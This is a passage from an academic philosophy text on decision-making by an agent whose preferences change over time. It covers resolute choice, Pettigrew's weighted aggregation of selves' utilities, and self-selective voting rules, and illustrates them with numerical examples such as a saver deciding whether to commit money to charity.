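These cases don't refute McClennen's argument about the saver. They are meant to show that preferences alone may not identify a best outcome, whereas the saver's selves at least agree that the deed is worse than the split. But the saver is more like Mark than like the regret minimiser, because the saver's second self judges by a new standard that it has no reason to distrust.

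### Changing preferences before acting

MacIntosh agrees that it can be beneficial to be an agent who will retaliate, but he doesn't accept that anyone can rationally act against the preferences they have at the time. He proposes that the leader first come to prefer retaliation for its own sake, at least against attackers whom the threat would have had a chance of deterring. If such an attack comes, retaliating will then be the act the leader most prefers. This makes the sixth step of McClennen's argument unnecessary.

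MacIntosh sees nothing irrational in acquiring a preference for this reason, though it may seem odd. People usually come to want something because of what it is like or what it will lead to, rather than because of what wanting it will lead to. MacIntosh adds that people who can't change their preferences by reflection may be able to change them in another way, such as by conditioning.

MacIntosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, tests the proposal on two deals over marbles. You want as many of someone's marbles as possible, but as things stand you will get none. In the first deal, you will get five if you come to want exactly five. In the second, you will get five if you come to hate marbles. MacIntosh thinks you should accept both deals, because both get you more marbles. But only the first leaves your later self content, because after the second you will have five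 marbles and want none.

One objection is that you can't satisfy a preference by getting rid of it. MacIntosh replies that people rationally buy life insurance to affect what happens after they die, when they no longer have any preferences. A preference can therefore guide action even if the agent won't have it when the outcome arrives. He also denies that you must take your later self's frustration into account. He argues that if you now prefer films to a house and will later prefer a house to films, following both preferences would mean ranking each above the other. But this only rules out adopting both rankings unchanged, since an agent could weigh them against each other and arrive at a single coherent ranking.

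In the saver's case, the first self has to make the revision, because once the second self has its new utilities, it can get its best outcome by keeping the money and has no reason to revise them. The first self would have to give itself an attachment to charity strong enough to survive old age. If this reduced its utility by k, it would be worth doing when 10 − k > 6, or k < 4. The second self would then give willingly, but it would give everything, because the first self has no reason to instil a taste for splitting the money. MacIntosh's method therefore makes no concession to the self that would otherwise have existed.

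### Distrust and regret

In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek defends keeping a resolution on different grounds. People plan in advance because they have little time to think and often make mistakes at the last minute. While he can still think clearly, Ulysses decides to go home, because he doubts that he will weigh the options properly outside the bar. The plan can protect him only if he doesn't reconsider it without new information, and his change of preference isn't new information because he foresaw it when he made the plan.

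Verbeek holds that Ulysses's decision to go home gives him a reason to disregard his later preference, but does not remove the option of entering the bar. Scott Shapiro had suggested that a genuine decision does remove other options, but Verbeek replies that deciding would then be a perfect cure for weakness of will.

The standard objection is that people can't create reasons just by deciding. Verbeek considers two ways to avoid it. John Broome holds that a decision creates only a requirement to carry it out or give it up, not a reason. Verbeek objects that this doesn't explain why plans should resist reconsideration. Govert den Hartogh compares a past decision to a doctor's orders, which are worth following only if the doctor is better placed to judge.

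Verbeek answers both with the example of a mother who has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides that Peter will get it if a coin lands heads and Jane if it lands tails. The coin lands tails, so it would now be unfair to give the treat to Peter. She could have assigned the sides the other way, so her decision helped to create the reason not to give it to him. Verbeek concludes that people do sometimes create reasons by deciding.

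Neither of Verbeek's points clearly helps the saver. The second self isn't confused or short of time, and Verbeek says people should not commit themselves against a genuine change in values. The mother's case might suggest that the second self owes something to the earlier self, who relied on it when giving up the deed. But the mother already accepts fairness to Jane as a reason, whereas the second self may not care about being fair to its earlier self.

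Verbeek also mentions that Ulysses may expect to regret an evening in the bar, an idea Michael Bratman developed in 1998. Under Bratman's *no-regret condition*, roughly, you should keep to a plan despite a change in preference if at the end you would be glad you had kept to it and would regret having abandoned it. Verbeek points out that expected regret is already a reason at the time of action, so it doesn't explain why Ulysses should decide in advance. But that makes it useful here, because it gives the tempted self its own reason to keep to the plan.

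The condition favours stopping after one episode for the person on a coffee break, who will later wish they had stopped. It doesn't favour drinking the toxin, since someone who has the million and skips the drink will have nothing to regret. It also doesn't favour splitting the saver's money, because the second self will never wish it had kept less. If a third self regained the first one's charitable ideals, the condition would favour giving. The condition separates passing temptations from lasting changes only by letting the self at the end of the plan decide, so someone whose last self is mistaken would need a different rule.

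### Commitments between selves

Jaffray looks for a practical way to carry out resolute choice. The selves in his model all have the same utilities, but they dislike unknown odds, which can reverse their preferences between bets.

Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent can accept a bet now or wait for a coin toss. After heads it can bet on red or black, and after tails on red or yellow. Any winning bet pays $100, and the later bets on black and yellow pay an extra $2 whether they win or lose. The plan to bet on black after heads and yellow after tails has a known one-third chance of winning, because the toss averages out the unknown proportion. But after the toss, the odds on black or yellow are unknown, so the agent prefers red. The bet available now wins in exactly the same cases as the plan but pays only $1 extra.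 A sophisticated agent knows it won't carry out the plan, so it takes this bet. It ends up $1 worse off, whatever happens, than if it had waited and kept to the plan.

Jaffray calls a strategy *dominated* if another gives at least as much money whatever happens and more in some cases. All the selves want more money, so they can agree to avoid dominated strategies. Under his simplest scheme, each self refuses any act that belongs to no undominated strategy, then chooses among the remaining acts as a sophisticated agent would. This prevents an agent from paying to return to a position it has already been in, or paying to avoid free information. But two selves may choose acts from different undominated strategies, and the resulting combination can be dominated.

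His stronger scheme therefore works with whole strategies. The agent assigns various sets of probabilities to the events and lists the strategy with the highest expected gain for each set. Ordinary backward induction can find these strategies. The agent then works back through the problem, letting each self choose by its own standards, but only among continuations of the listed strategies. A later self may have to give up its favourite act if that act doesn't fit the strategy an earlier self selects.

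We can adapt the simpler scheme to the saver by calling a plan dominated if both selves prefer another. The deed is dominated, so the first self has to wait. Keeping the money is undominated because no other plan is better for the second self, so it keeps the money. Without the deed, its only protection, the first self gets 0 instead of 6. To make the scheme fair to the first self, the second would also have to refuse any act that left the first worse off than the deed. This would rule out keeping the money, and the second self would choose the split over the gift, giving both selves 7. But this stronger commitment again requires the second self to act against its own utilities.

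### Which standards each approach meets

The table assumes that the agent could also adopt a procedure that always maximises the first self's utilities.

| Approach | Result | Optimal for every self | Step-wise stable and revision-proof | Self-recommending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deed with a fee | The saver signs | No | Yes | No |
| Free deed | The saver signs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MacIntosh's revision, if free and lasting | The second self gives willingly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
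| McClennen's resolve | The second self gives or splits | No | No | Yes |
| Jaffray's simpler scheme, adapted | The second self keeps the money | No | No | No |
| Verbeek's commitment | Ulysses goes home | If he accepts that his later judgment is unreliable | On the same condition | On the same condition |
| Bratman's condition | The person on a break watches one episode | No | No | Yes |

McClennen's resolve fails the middle test because the second self gains 3 by keeping the money instead of splitting it, or 10 instead of giving it away. It recommends itself if we choose among procedures by the same standard, accepting what leaves both selves better off than distrust would. Jaffray's simpler scheme is also unstable, but there it is the first self who would gain, by 6, from signing. It doesn't recommend itself, because a first self choosing among undominated procedures would pick one that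 led to the gift. Bratman's condition recommends itself because the person will be glad at the end to have followed it, but while the second episode is available they still prefer to watch it.

Verbeek's Ulysses can do better than either. If he agrees outside the bar that his judgment inside it is unreliable, then his considered estimate at every point is that going home is best, and his earlier and later selves have no real conflict.

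Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent belongs with MacIntosh's revision because it arranges for its successors to serve its first utilities. But the definition requires optimality after every possible history, and their theorem covers only the points the agent actually reaches.

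## Weighing the utilities of all selves

Under resolute choice, the saver's second self gives up money because of a plan it adopted earlier, although its present utilities favour keeping everything. If it considered the first self's wishes when working out what is best, it might split the money without any such resolve. Pettigrew defends a procedure like this, the Aggregate Utility Solution. He treats a person's selves as a group, and each self, when its turn comes, chooses for the group using a weighted sum of all their utilities.

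### The weighted sum

In this theory, a state specifies how the world is and also which utilities the agent has at each time. Let Uᵢ be the utilities of self i in state s, and let αᵢ be its weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The aggregate utility of an act in a state is

U*(a & s) = Σ αᵢ × Uᵢ(a & s), summed over the selves i.

The agent then maximises the expectation of this sum:

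V(a) = Σ P(s‖a) × U*(a & s), summed over the states s.

The credences P are only the agent's present ones. Pettigrew explains this by imagining someone who has to decide for a group. If she has already learned what she can from the other members' opinions, they can't complain that she relies on her own credences, because they all want the truth and her credences are her best attempt at it. But they could complain if she used only her own utilities.

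The weights can determine which option an agent should choose. Aneri has to choose between joining the police and taking a conservation post. Suppose she now values police work at 3 and conservation work at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value police work at 10, and if she takes the conservation post, her utilities won't change. Pettigrew ignores her past selves for simplicity and gives her present self the weight α and her future self the weight 1 − α. Joining the police is then worth 3α + 10(1 − α), and the conservation post is worth 5, so she should join the police if α is less than 5/7.

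Pettigrew adds that the states must specify everything that any of the agent's selves will ever care about. Otherwise, the ranking of the acts could depend on how finely she describes the states.

### Why a weighted average

We can combine utilities in other ways, such as multiplying them or taking the median. Pettigrew argues for the weighted average, or *linear pooling*, starting from what he calls the principle of minimal mutilation. A compromise between several selves should be no further from their utilities than necessary, so we should reject it if some alternative is closer to every self's utilities.

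To apply the principle, we need a measure of distance between two selves. Pettigrew lays down five conditions:

- The distance depends only on the pairs of values the selves assign, not on which options they assign them to.
- Adding an option that both selves value equally makes no difference.
- If there is only one option, the distance increases continuously with the gap between the two values.
- If two selves are equally far from a third on some options, and one of them is closer to it on the rest, that one is closer overall.
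- If two selves rank a pair of options the same way, swapping one self's values for the pair increases the distance, and equal swaps increase it equally.

Only ordinary straight-line distance and its rescalings meet all these conditions. Pettigrew then uses a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's, by which a compromise is a weighted average if and only if no other compromise is closer to every self.

We can check this in the saver's case by listing each self's utilities for giving, splitting and keeping as coordinates. The first self is at (10, 7, 0) and the second at (0, 7, 10). A compromise at (5, 5, 5) has a squared distance of 25 + 4 + 25 = 54 from each. The equal average, (5, 7, 5), has a squared distance of only 50 from each. We can't improve on the average for both selves at once, because for any other point c,

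½d(first, c)² + ½d(second, c)² = 50 + d(average, c)².

The right-hand side is more than 50, so c is further from at least one of the selves.

The argument for averaging depends heavily on the last of the five conditions. Suppose we measured distance by adding up the gaps, which is called city-block distance. The average would then be 10 from each self, but so would (0, 7, 0), which we get by multiplying the two selves' values and taking square roots. City-block distance violates the last condition because a swap doesn't change it when one self values both options more than the other self values either. Pettigrew includes the condition so that the distance reflects how far two selves agree in their rankings. Someone who thinks that only the gaps matter could reject the condition, and with it the argument for averaging.

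Pettigrew concedes that no way of combining attitudes has every attractive feature, but linear pooling has several. For example, it preserves any preference that all the selves share, so the deed ranks below the split whatever the weights. But the argument doesn't favour any particular weights, and even a self that gives itself all the weight is using a weighted average.

### When every self endorses the result

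If all of an agent's selves use the same weights and measure the utilities on the same scales, they share one utility function for whole lives, U*, even though their own utilities differ. If their beliefs also change only by learning, so that each self's credences are the earlier ones conditional on what it has learned since, a plan that is best at the outset will still be best later.

To see why, let p be a plan that maximises expected aggregate utility at the start, and suppose that after learning e some self could do better by switching to q. The agent could have planned from the start to follow q if it learned e and p otherwise. This plan would have been better than p by the probability of e times the gain from switching, so p would not have been best. The argument covers only events with positive probability under the plan. At points the plan never reaches, the agent can add the best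 continuation, which backward induction will find in a finite problem.

Such a plan is optimal for every self by aggregate utility, so no self has a reason to depart from it or replace it. The procedure is also self-recommending, like any procedure that always maximises one fixed utility function. But these standards are defined in terms of each self's own utilities, and we have to decide whether those are the aggregate utilities or the local ones. The saver's second self locally values keeping the money at 10 and splitting it at 7, so a plan to split the money isn't even step-wise stable if we judge by local utilities. It is ratifiable only in the sense that a self that decides by the weighted sum will endorse it.

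The proof also requires each self to keep giving weight to past selves. Suppose the first self gives both selves equal weight, but the second counts only present and future selves. Then the first plans to split the money, but the second keeps it. Strotz's consumer can safely ignore the past because nothing he does will change how much he enjoyed last year, but a past self's utilities can rank outcomes that are still open.

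### Selves that favour themselves

Let w be the weight of the saver's first self and 1 − w the weight of the second. Then giving is worth 10w, splitting is worth 7, keeping is worth 10(1 − w), and the deed is worth 7w − 1.

| Weight of the first self | Give | Split | Keep | Deed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3.9 |
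| 0.8 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 4.6 |

The split is at least as good as giving if 10w ≤ 7, and at least as good as keeping if 10(1 − w) ≤ 7, so it ranks first, alone or tied, when w is from 0.3 to 0.7. This range is symmetrical, so the split ranks first for both selves exactly when each gives its own utilities a weight from 0.3 to 0.7. The selves can use different weights. For example, if each gives itself 0.6, they disagree about the value of giving and keeping, but both rank the split first.

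Outside this range the conflict returns. Suppose the first self gives itself a weight of 0.7 and the second gives itself 0.8. If the first waits, the second will keep everything, because by its weights keeping is worth 8 and splitting is worth 7. The first self values that outcome at 3 and the deed at 3.9, so it signs the deed. Although each self now gives the other some weight and both prefer the split to the deed, they still end up paying the lawyer.

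Pettigrew expects weights to shift in this way. Following Derek Parfit, he thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves with whom one shares more memories, beliefs, character traits and values. The philosopher Arif Ahmed objected that these connections don't fade at a constant rate. We lose many of our memories within an hour, so I am much more closely connected to my self a minute from now than to my self an hour from now. But I am about equally connected to my self a year and a minute from now and my self a year and an hour from now. When the year has passed, the relative weights of those two selves will have changed, and my preferences may reverse. I could then lose money like Arntzenius's customer, who pays to change an order for orange juice and pays again to change it back.

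Pettigrew accepts that shifting weights make an agent exploitable but denies that this makes the agent irrational. His example is someone who prefers one musical in the morning and another in the afternoon, so they buy a ticket to the first and then pay to exchange it. If they had preferred the second musical all day, they would have saved money. But if they could have chosen only in the morning, that steady preference would have led to a worse choice by their actual morning preferences. No alternative set of preferences does better in every situation, and there is no single utility function for judging whether one does better on average. This is a good defence of each self's rationality, but it does not make the procedure ratifiable, since the morning self would still like to stop the afternoon self from making the exchange.

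An agent could avoid the problem by keeping the weights fixed, and Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to do that is to give every self the same weight. His first objection to this is that the agent would feel alienated from decisions that gave a self fifty years away, with whom they might share almost nothing, as much say as the self who has to choose. His second, the Stoic objection, is that equal weights will often require people to acquire whichever values their circumstances will satisfy. Suppose Aneri has one present self and nine later ones. With equal weights, joining the police is worth (3 + 9 × 10)/10 = 9.3, and the conservation post is still worth 5. Even if she now hated the idea of police work and valued it at −30, joining would be worth 6.

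The result of equal weighting also depends on how we count selves. If we count one self for each year, and the saver spends ten years with charitable ideals and forty without them, the charitable selves have a total weight of 0.2 and the saver should keep the money. If we count one self for each set of values, the saver should split it.

### Measuring two selves on one scale

A weighted sum makes no sense if the selves' utilities are on unrelated scales. Suppose both of the saver's selves have equal weight and we triple the second self's utilities, which still represent the same preferences. Giving is now worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5, splitting (7 + 21)/2 = 14, and keeping (0 + 30)/2 = 15, so keeping replaces splitting as the best option. Tripling the utilities has the same effect as reducing the first self's weight from a half to a quarter. If we multiply the second self's original utilities by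 k, splitting stays the best option only if k is between 3/7 and 7/3.

The zero point of each self's utility scale also matters when the agent's choice affects which selves will exist. If Aneri's present self has a weight of 0.8, joining the police is worth 4.4 and she should take the conservation post. Adding 5 to all of her police self's utilities raises the value of joining to 5.4, so she should join. The saver doesn't face this difficulty. Both selves exist whatever happens, so adding a constant to either column raises the value of every outcome equally.

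Pettigrew considers several ways to find a common scale. One comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proposed that we imagine ourselves in other people's positions, with their tastes, and ask which position we would prefer. This may be difficult even with one's own later selves, because someone without children may be unable to imagine accurately what it is like to have a parent's concerns.

A second method assigns 0 to every self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. Pettigrew objects that a person could then change their utilities just by imagining new horrors. Michael keeps thinking of worse possibilities, and each time the value of a lemon ice cream goes up. In the saver's case, suppose the second self thinks of a nightmare that it values at −90, while the first self minds it no more than keeping the money. On the new scale, the second self values giving at 0.90, splitting at 0.97 and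 keeping at 1. The first self still values them at 1, 0.7 and 0. The totals are 1.90, 1.67 and 1. A fear unrelated to the money has made the second self's wishes about it almost irrelevant, and with equal weights the saver should give everything away.

A third method is to find two outcomes that a person values as much now as before. Aneri might say that she likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much as she always did. But a full description of an outcome in which she eats chocolate also specifies her job, and her utilities for every outcome that includes police work have risen. At most, she can say that having chocolate rather than vanilla adds as much to her life as it used to, which fixes the unit of her later scale but not its zero.

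Pettigrew's own solution is to compare a change in utility over time with a difference in utility at one time. A later self judges that its utility for some outcome has changed by an amount equal to the earlier gap between two outcomes. Two such judgments fix the unit and the zero of its scale. For example, the saver might judge in old age that the value of keeping the money has risen by the old gap between giving and keeping, and that the value of giving has fallen by the same amount. The first self valued giving at 10 and keeping at 0, so the second must value keeping at 10 and giving at 0, as in the original table. The gambles the second self would accept then determine its utility for the split. If it had been right to treble the second self's utilities, keeping would have gained three times as much.

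Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make such comparisons, since they need only compare differences. But the first self has to choose before its successor can compare anything, so it must predict the successor's comparisons. And if the two selves would judge the change differently, they don't share a utility function, even if they agree on equal weights. The first self might plan to split the money based on its own scale, and the second might then keep the money because it uses a different one.

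### Fernando's pension

Even with a common scale, the procedure can't determine a choice until someone sets the weights. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, makes this point with the case of Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. In the published version, he expects that in retirement he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should opt in. But on the saver's numbers, opting in is worth 10 to his present self and 0 to his retired self, while staying out is worth 0 to his present self and 10 to his retired self. He should therefore opt in if his present self has more than half the weight and stay out if it has less. The theory requires only that the weights add up to 1, so it permits either choice.

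Pettigrew thinks rationality places few limits on how much weight a person gives each self, but that some weights are more reasonable than others. Fernando is more closely connected to his present self than to his retired self, so it is reasonable for him to give his present self more weight and opt in. Giving more weight to nearer selves also keeps people from dropping their values whenever other values would be easier to satisfy.

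Burri replies with the case of Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction. She now wants to spend the money on portraits, but expects that in retirement she will want to give it to charity. By Pettigrew's reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks we could reasonably say instead that Fernanda's later values deserve more weight because they are morally better. Burri points out that Pettigrew's theory can easily accommodate this, since he never claimed to list every consideration that bears on the weights. But a theory that can accommodate either answer offers limited practical guidance. Burri doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

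The two proposals also differ in whether later selves would accept the weights. If closeness determines the weights, Fernando's retired self will be closest to itself, give itself the most weight and wish he had never opted in. The scheme works only because he can't leave it. If moral worth determines the weights, they needn't change with time, and all of his selves could share them. But his selves would have to agree about which values are morally better, and a self that has stopped caring about charity may also have changed its mind about that.

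### Preferences the agent has given up

Giving weight to future selves seems natural, since they have to live with the results. It is less clear why anyone should give weight to preferences they no longer have. Pettigrew's example is Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but has lost all interest in it and now wants to study physics. On the day she receives a university place, some friends invite her to join their band. Her younger self would have been thrilled, but that would be an odd reason for her to accept.

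In a later essay, Pettigrew describes the present self as holding power on behalf of the whole person for a while before passing it on. Its decisions affect future selves, so it owes their values some consideration. He suggests that it may also owe something to the past selves whose sacrifices put it where it is now. He compares these obligations to a moral duty and thinks they leave a lot of freedom in choosing the exact weights.

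This reply gives Blandine little reason to join the band unless her years of music helped the physicist she wants to become. The reply fits the saver better. The second self has the money only because the first went without things to save it, and perhaps also because the first trusted it enough not to sign the deed. If what the second self owes the first is worth a weight of at least 0.3, it should be willing to split the money. A first self that had inherited the money and left the deed unsigned out of laziness would have a weaker claim.

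The reply makes the weight of a past self depend on what that self did. This is compatible with shared weights as long as every self would assign the same weight to the same history. But later selves may not honour a duty to past selves. In a survey of responses to temptation, Pettigrew says that selves can rationally compromise because they identify as members of a team. A second self that doesn't identify with the first can keep the money without being inconsistent, even if we think it ungrateful. Pettigrew's procedure does constrain the second self less than resolute choice, which he criticises for letting "the dead hand of the past" control later decisions. In a weighted sum, the utilities of past selves count but can be outweighed.

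### Voting rules that choose themselves

If a person's selves are like a group, they might vote instead of adding up their utilities. A vote needs only each self's ranking of the options, so it wouldn't require putting their utilities on a common scale. But the selves must first choose a voting rule, and they may disagree about that too.

Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, asks which voting rules would select themselves. Each voter ranks the available rules by the outcomes they would produce, and the group then applies one of the rules to these rankings. A rule is *universally self-selective* if it selects itself for any voter preferences and any finite set of other rules. When several rules produce the same outcome, the rule only needs to select itself under at least one way of breaking the ties.

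Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* shows how the Borda count fails this test. The Borda count gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. Suppose two voters rank five options a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. With 4 points for first place and 0 for last, a gets 8 points and b gets 9, so b wins. If the first voter were a dictator, the group would get a, which two of the three voters prefer to b. So when the group uses the Borda count to choose between the Borda count and the dictatorship, it picks the dictatorship.

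Koray proves that the problem is general when there are three or more options. Suppose a rule treats all options alike and picks any option every voter ranks first. It is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning it always picks one particular voter's favourite. For the saver, the two dictatorial rules are to always follow the first self's utilities and to always follow the second self's, and neither leads to the split.

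Koray and Slinko think this test is too demanding, because a rule has to choose itself even when its rivals include rules that no society would consider. They therefore allow only rivals that never pick an option when everyone prefers another. Besides dictatorships, one new kind of rule then passes. It discards every option that everyone likes less than some other option, then picks the remaining option that a particular voter likes least. This doesn't help an agent with only two selves. The selves must rank the remaining options in opposite orders, because any option they both liked less than another would have been discarded. The remaining option that one self likes least is therefore the other's favourite, so the new rules are the same as the old dictatorships.

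Koray's theorem doesn't apply to the weighted sum because the weighted sum uses more than rankings. An agent who uses it to choose among rules will value each rule by the aggregate utility of its outcome, and no rule's outcome can have a higher aggregate utility than the one the weighted sum picks. In the saver's case, rankings alone give no reason to favour the split. If each self gives 2, 1 and 0 points to the three outcomes of waiting, every outcome has a Borda count of 2. The reason to favour the split is that each self values it at 7 rather than, say, 4. Without a common scale for the selves' utilities, we would lose this reason and could not use the weighted sum.

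Using more than rankings has another drawback. Koray shows that, for the kind of rules he considers, universal self-selectivity is equivalent to two conditions together: the choice between two options doesn't depend on how voters rank other options, and no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. The weighted sum doesn't meet the second condition. The saver's second self could get all the money by exaggerating threefold how much it cares, and under Pettigrew's method for finding a common scale, the later self makes the comparison.

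Koray's theorem also allows voting in particular cases, because it requires a rule to choose itself in every possible situation. Koray and Slinko give an example with nineteen voters in which four rules each choose themselves. An agent who knows what its selves will want could look for a rule that chooses itself given those preferences.

### Rules that survive a vote

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) sets a weaker test for voting rules. Voters decide whether to keep the status quo or adopt a change, and a rule is the number of votes, s, that a change requires. When the voters choose the rule, each knows only the probability that he or she will favour change. Each gets a utility of 1 if the preferred side wins and 0 otherwise. A rule is *self-stable* if, for every rival rule, fewer than s voters would prefer to switch to it. A self-stable rule doesn't have to be the one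 the voters would pick from scratch, because the rule already in place has an advantage.

If all the voters are equally likely to favour change, majority rule is self-stable, and for an odd number of voters no other rule is. This holds even if all of them are very conservative, because each expects to be in the majority more often than not. But some groups have no self-stable rule. In one example, three of five voters each have a probability of 1/2 of favouring change, and the other two have probabilities of 3/8 and 3/16. The first three most prefer a rule that requires two votes for change, the fourth prefers three, and the fifth prefers four. If the rule is two votes, the last two voters can raise it to three. If it is three, the first three can lower it to two, and if it is four, the first four can lower it to three. All five would abandon a rule of one vote or five.

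Two voters never face this problem, because requiring both to agree is always self-stable. Let p and q be the first and second voters' probabilities of favouring change. The first voter's expected utility is p + (1 − p)(1 − q) if change requires one vote and pq + (1 − p) if it requires two. The difference is p − q, so the voter more likely to favour change prefers a one-vote rule and the other prefers a two-vote rule. The more conservative voter can replace a one-vote rule alone, but replacing a two-vote rule takes both votes, and at most one voter wants to.

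Barbera and Jackson also study constitutions with two rules, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing that rule. They prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions, with unanimity required to change it, is always self-stable. In California, by contrast, voters needed a two-thirds majority until 2000 to approve certain taxes and bonds for schools, but only a simple majority to change that requirement. They lowered it to 55% that year, with 53.4% of the vote.

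A person's selves could adopt a similar pair of rules, using shared weights for ordinary decisions and changing those weights only if every self agrees. The saver's second self would want more weight, but the first would refuse. However, the two selves never vote at the same time. Barbera and Jackson assume that everyone affected by a change of rule is present to vote on it, but once the first self has waited, the second can change the weights with nobody there to object. The first self could appoint a trustee to refuse on its behalf, but it would then be binding its successor again, and would probably have to pay a fee to do so.
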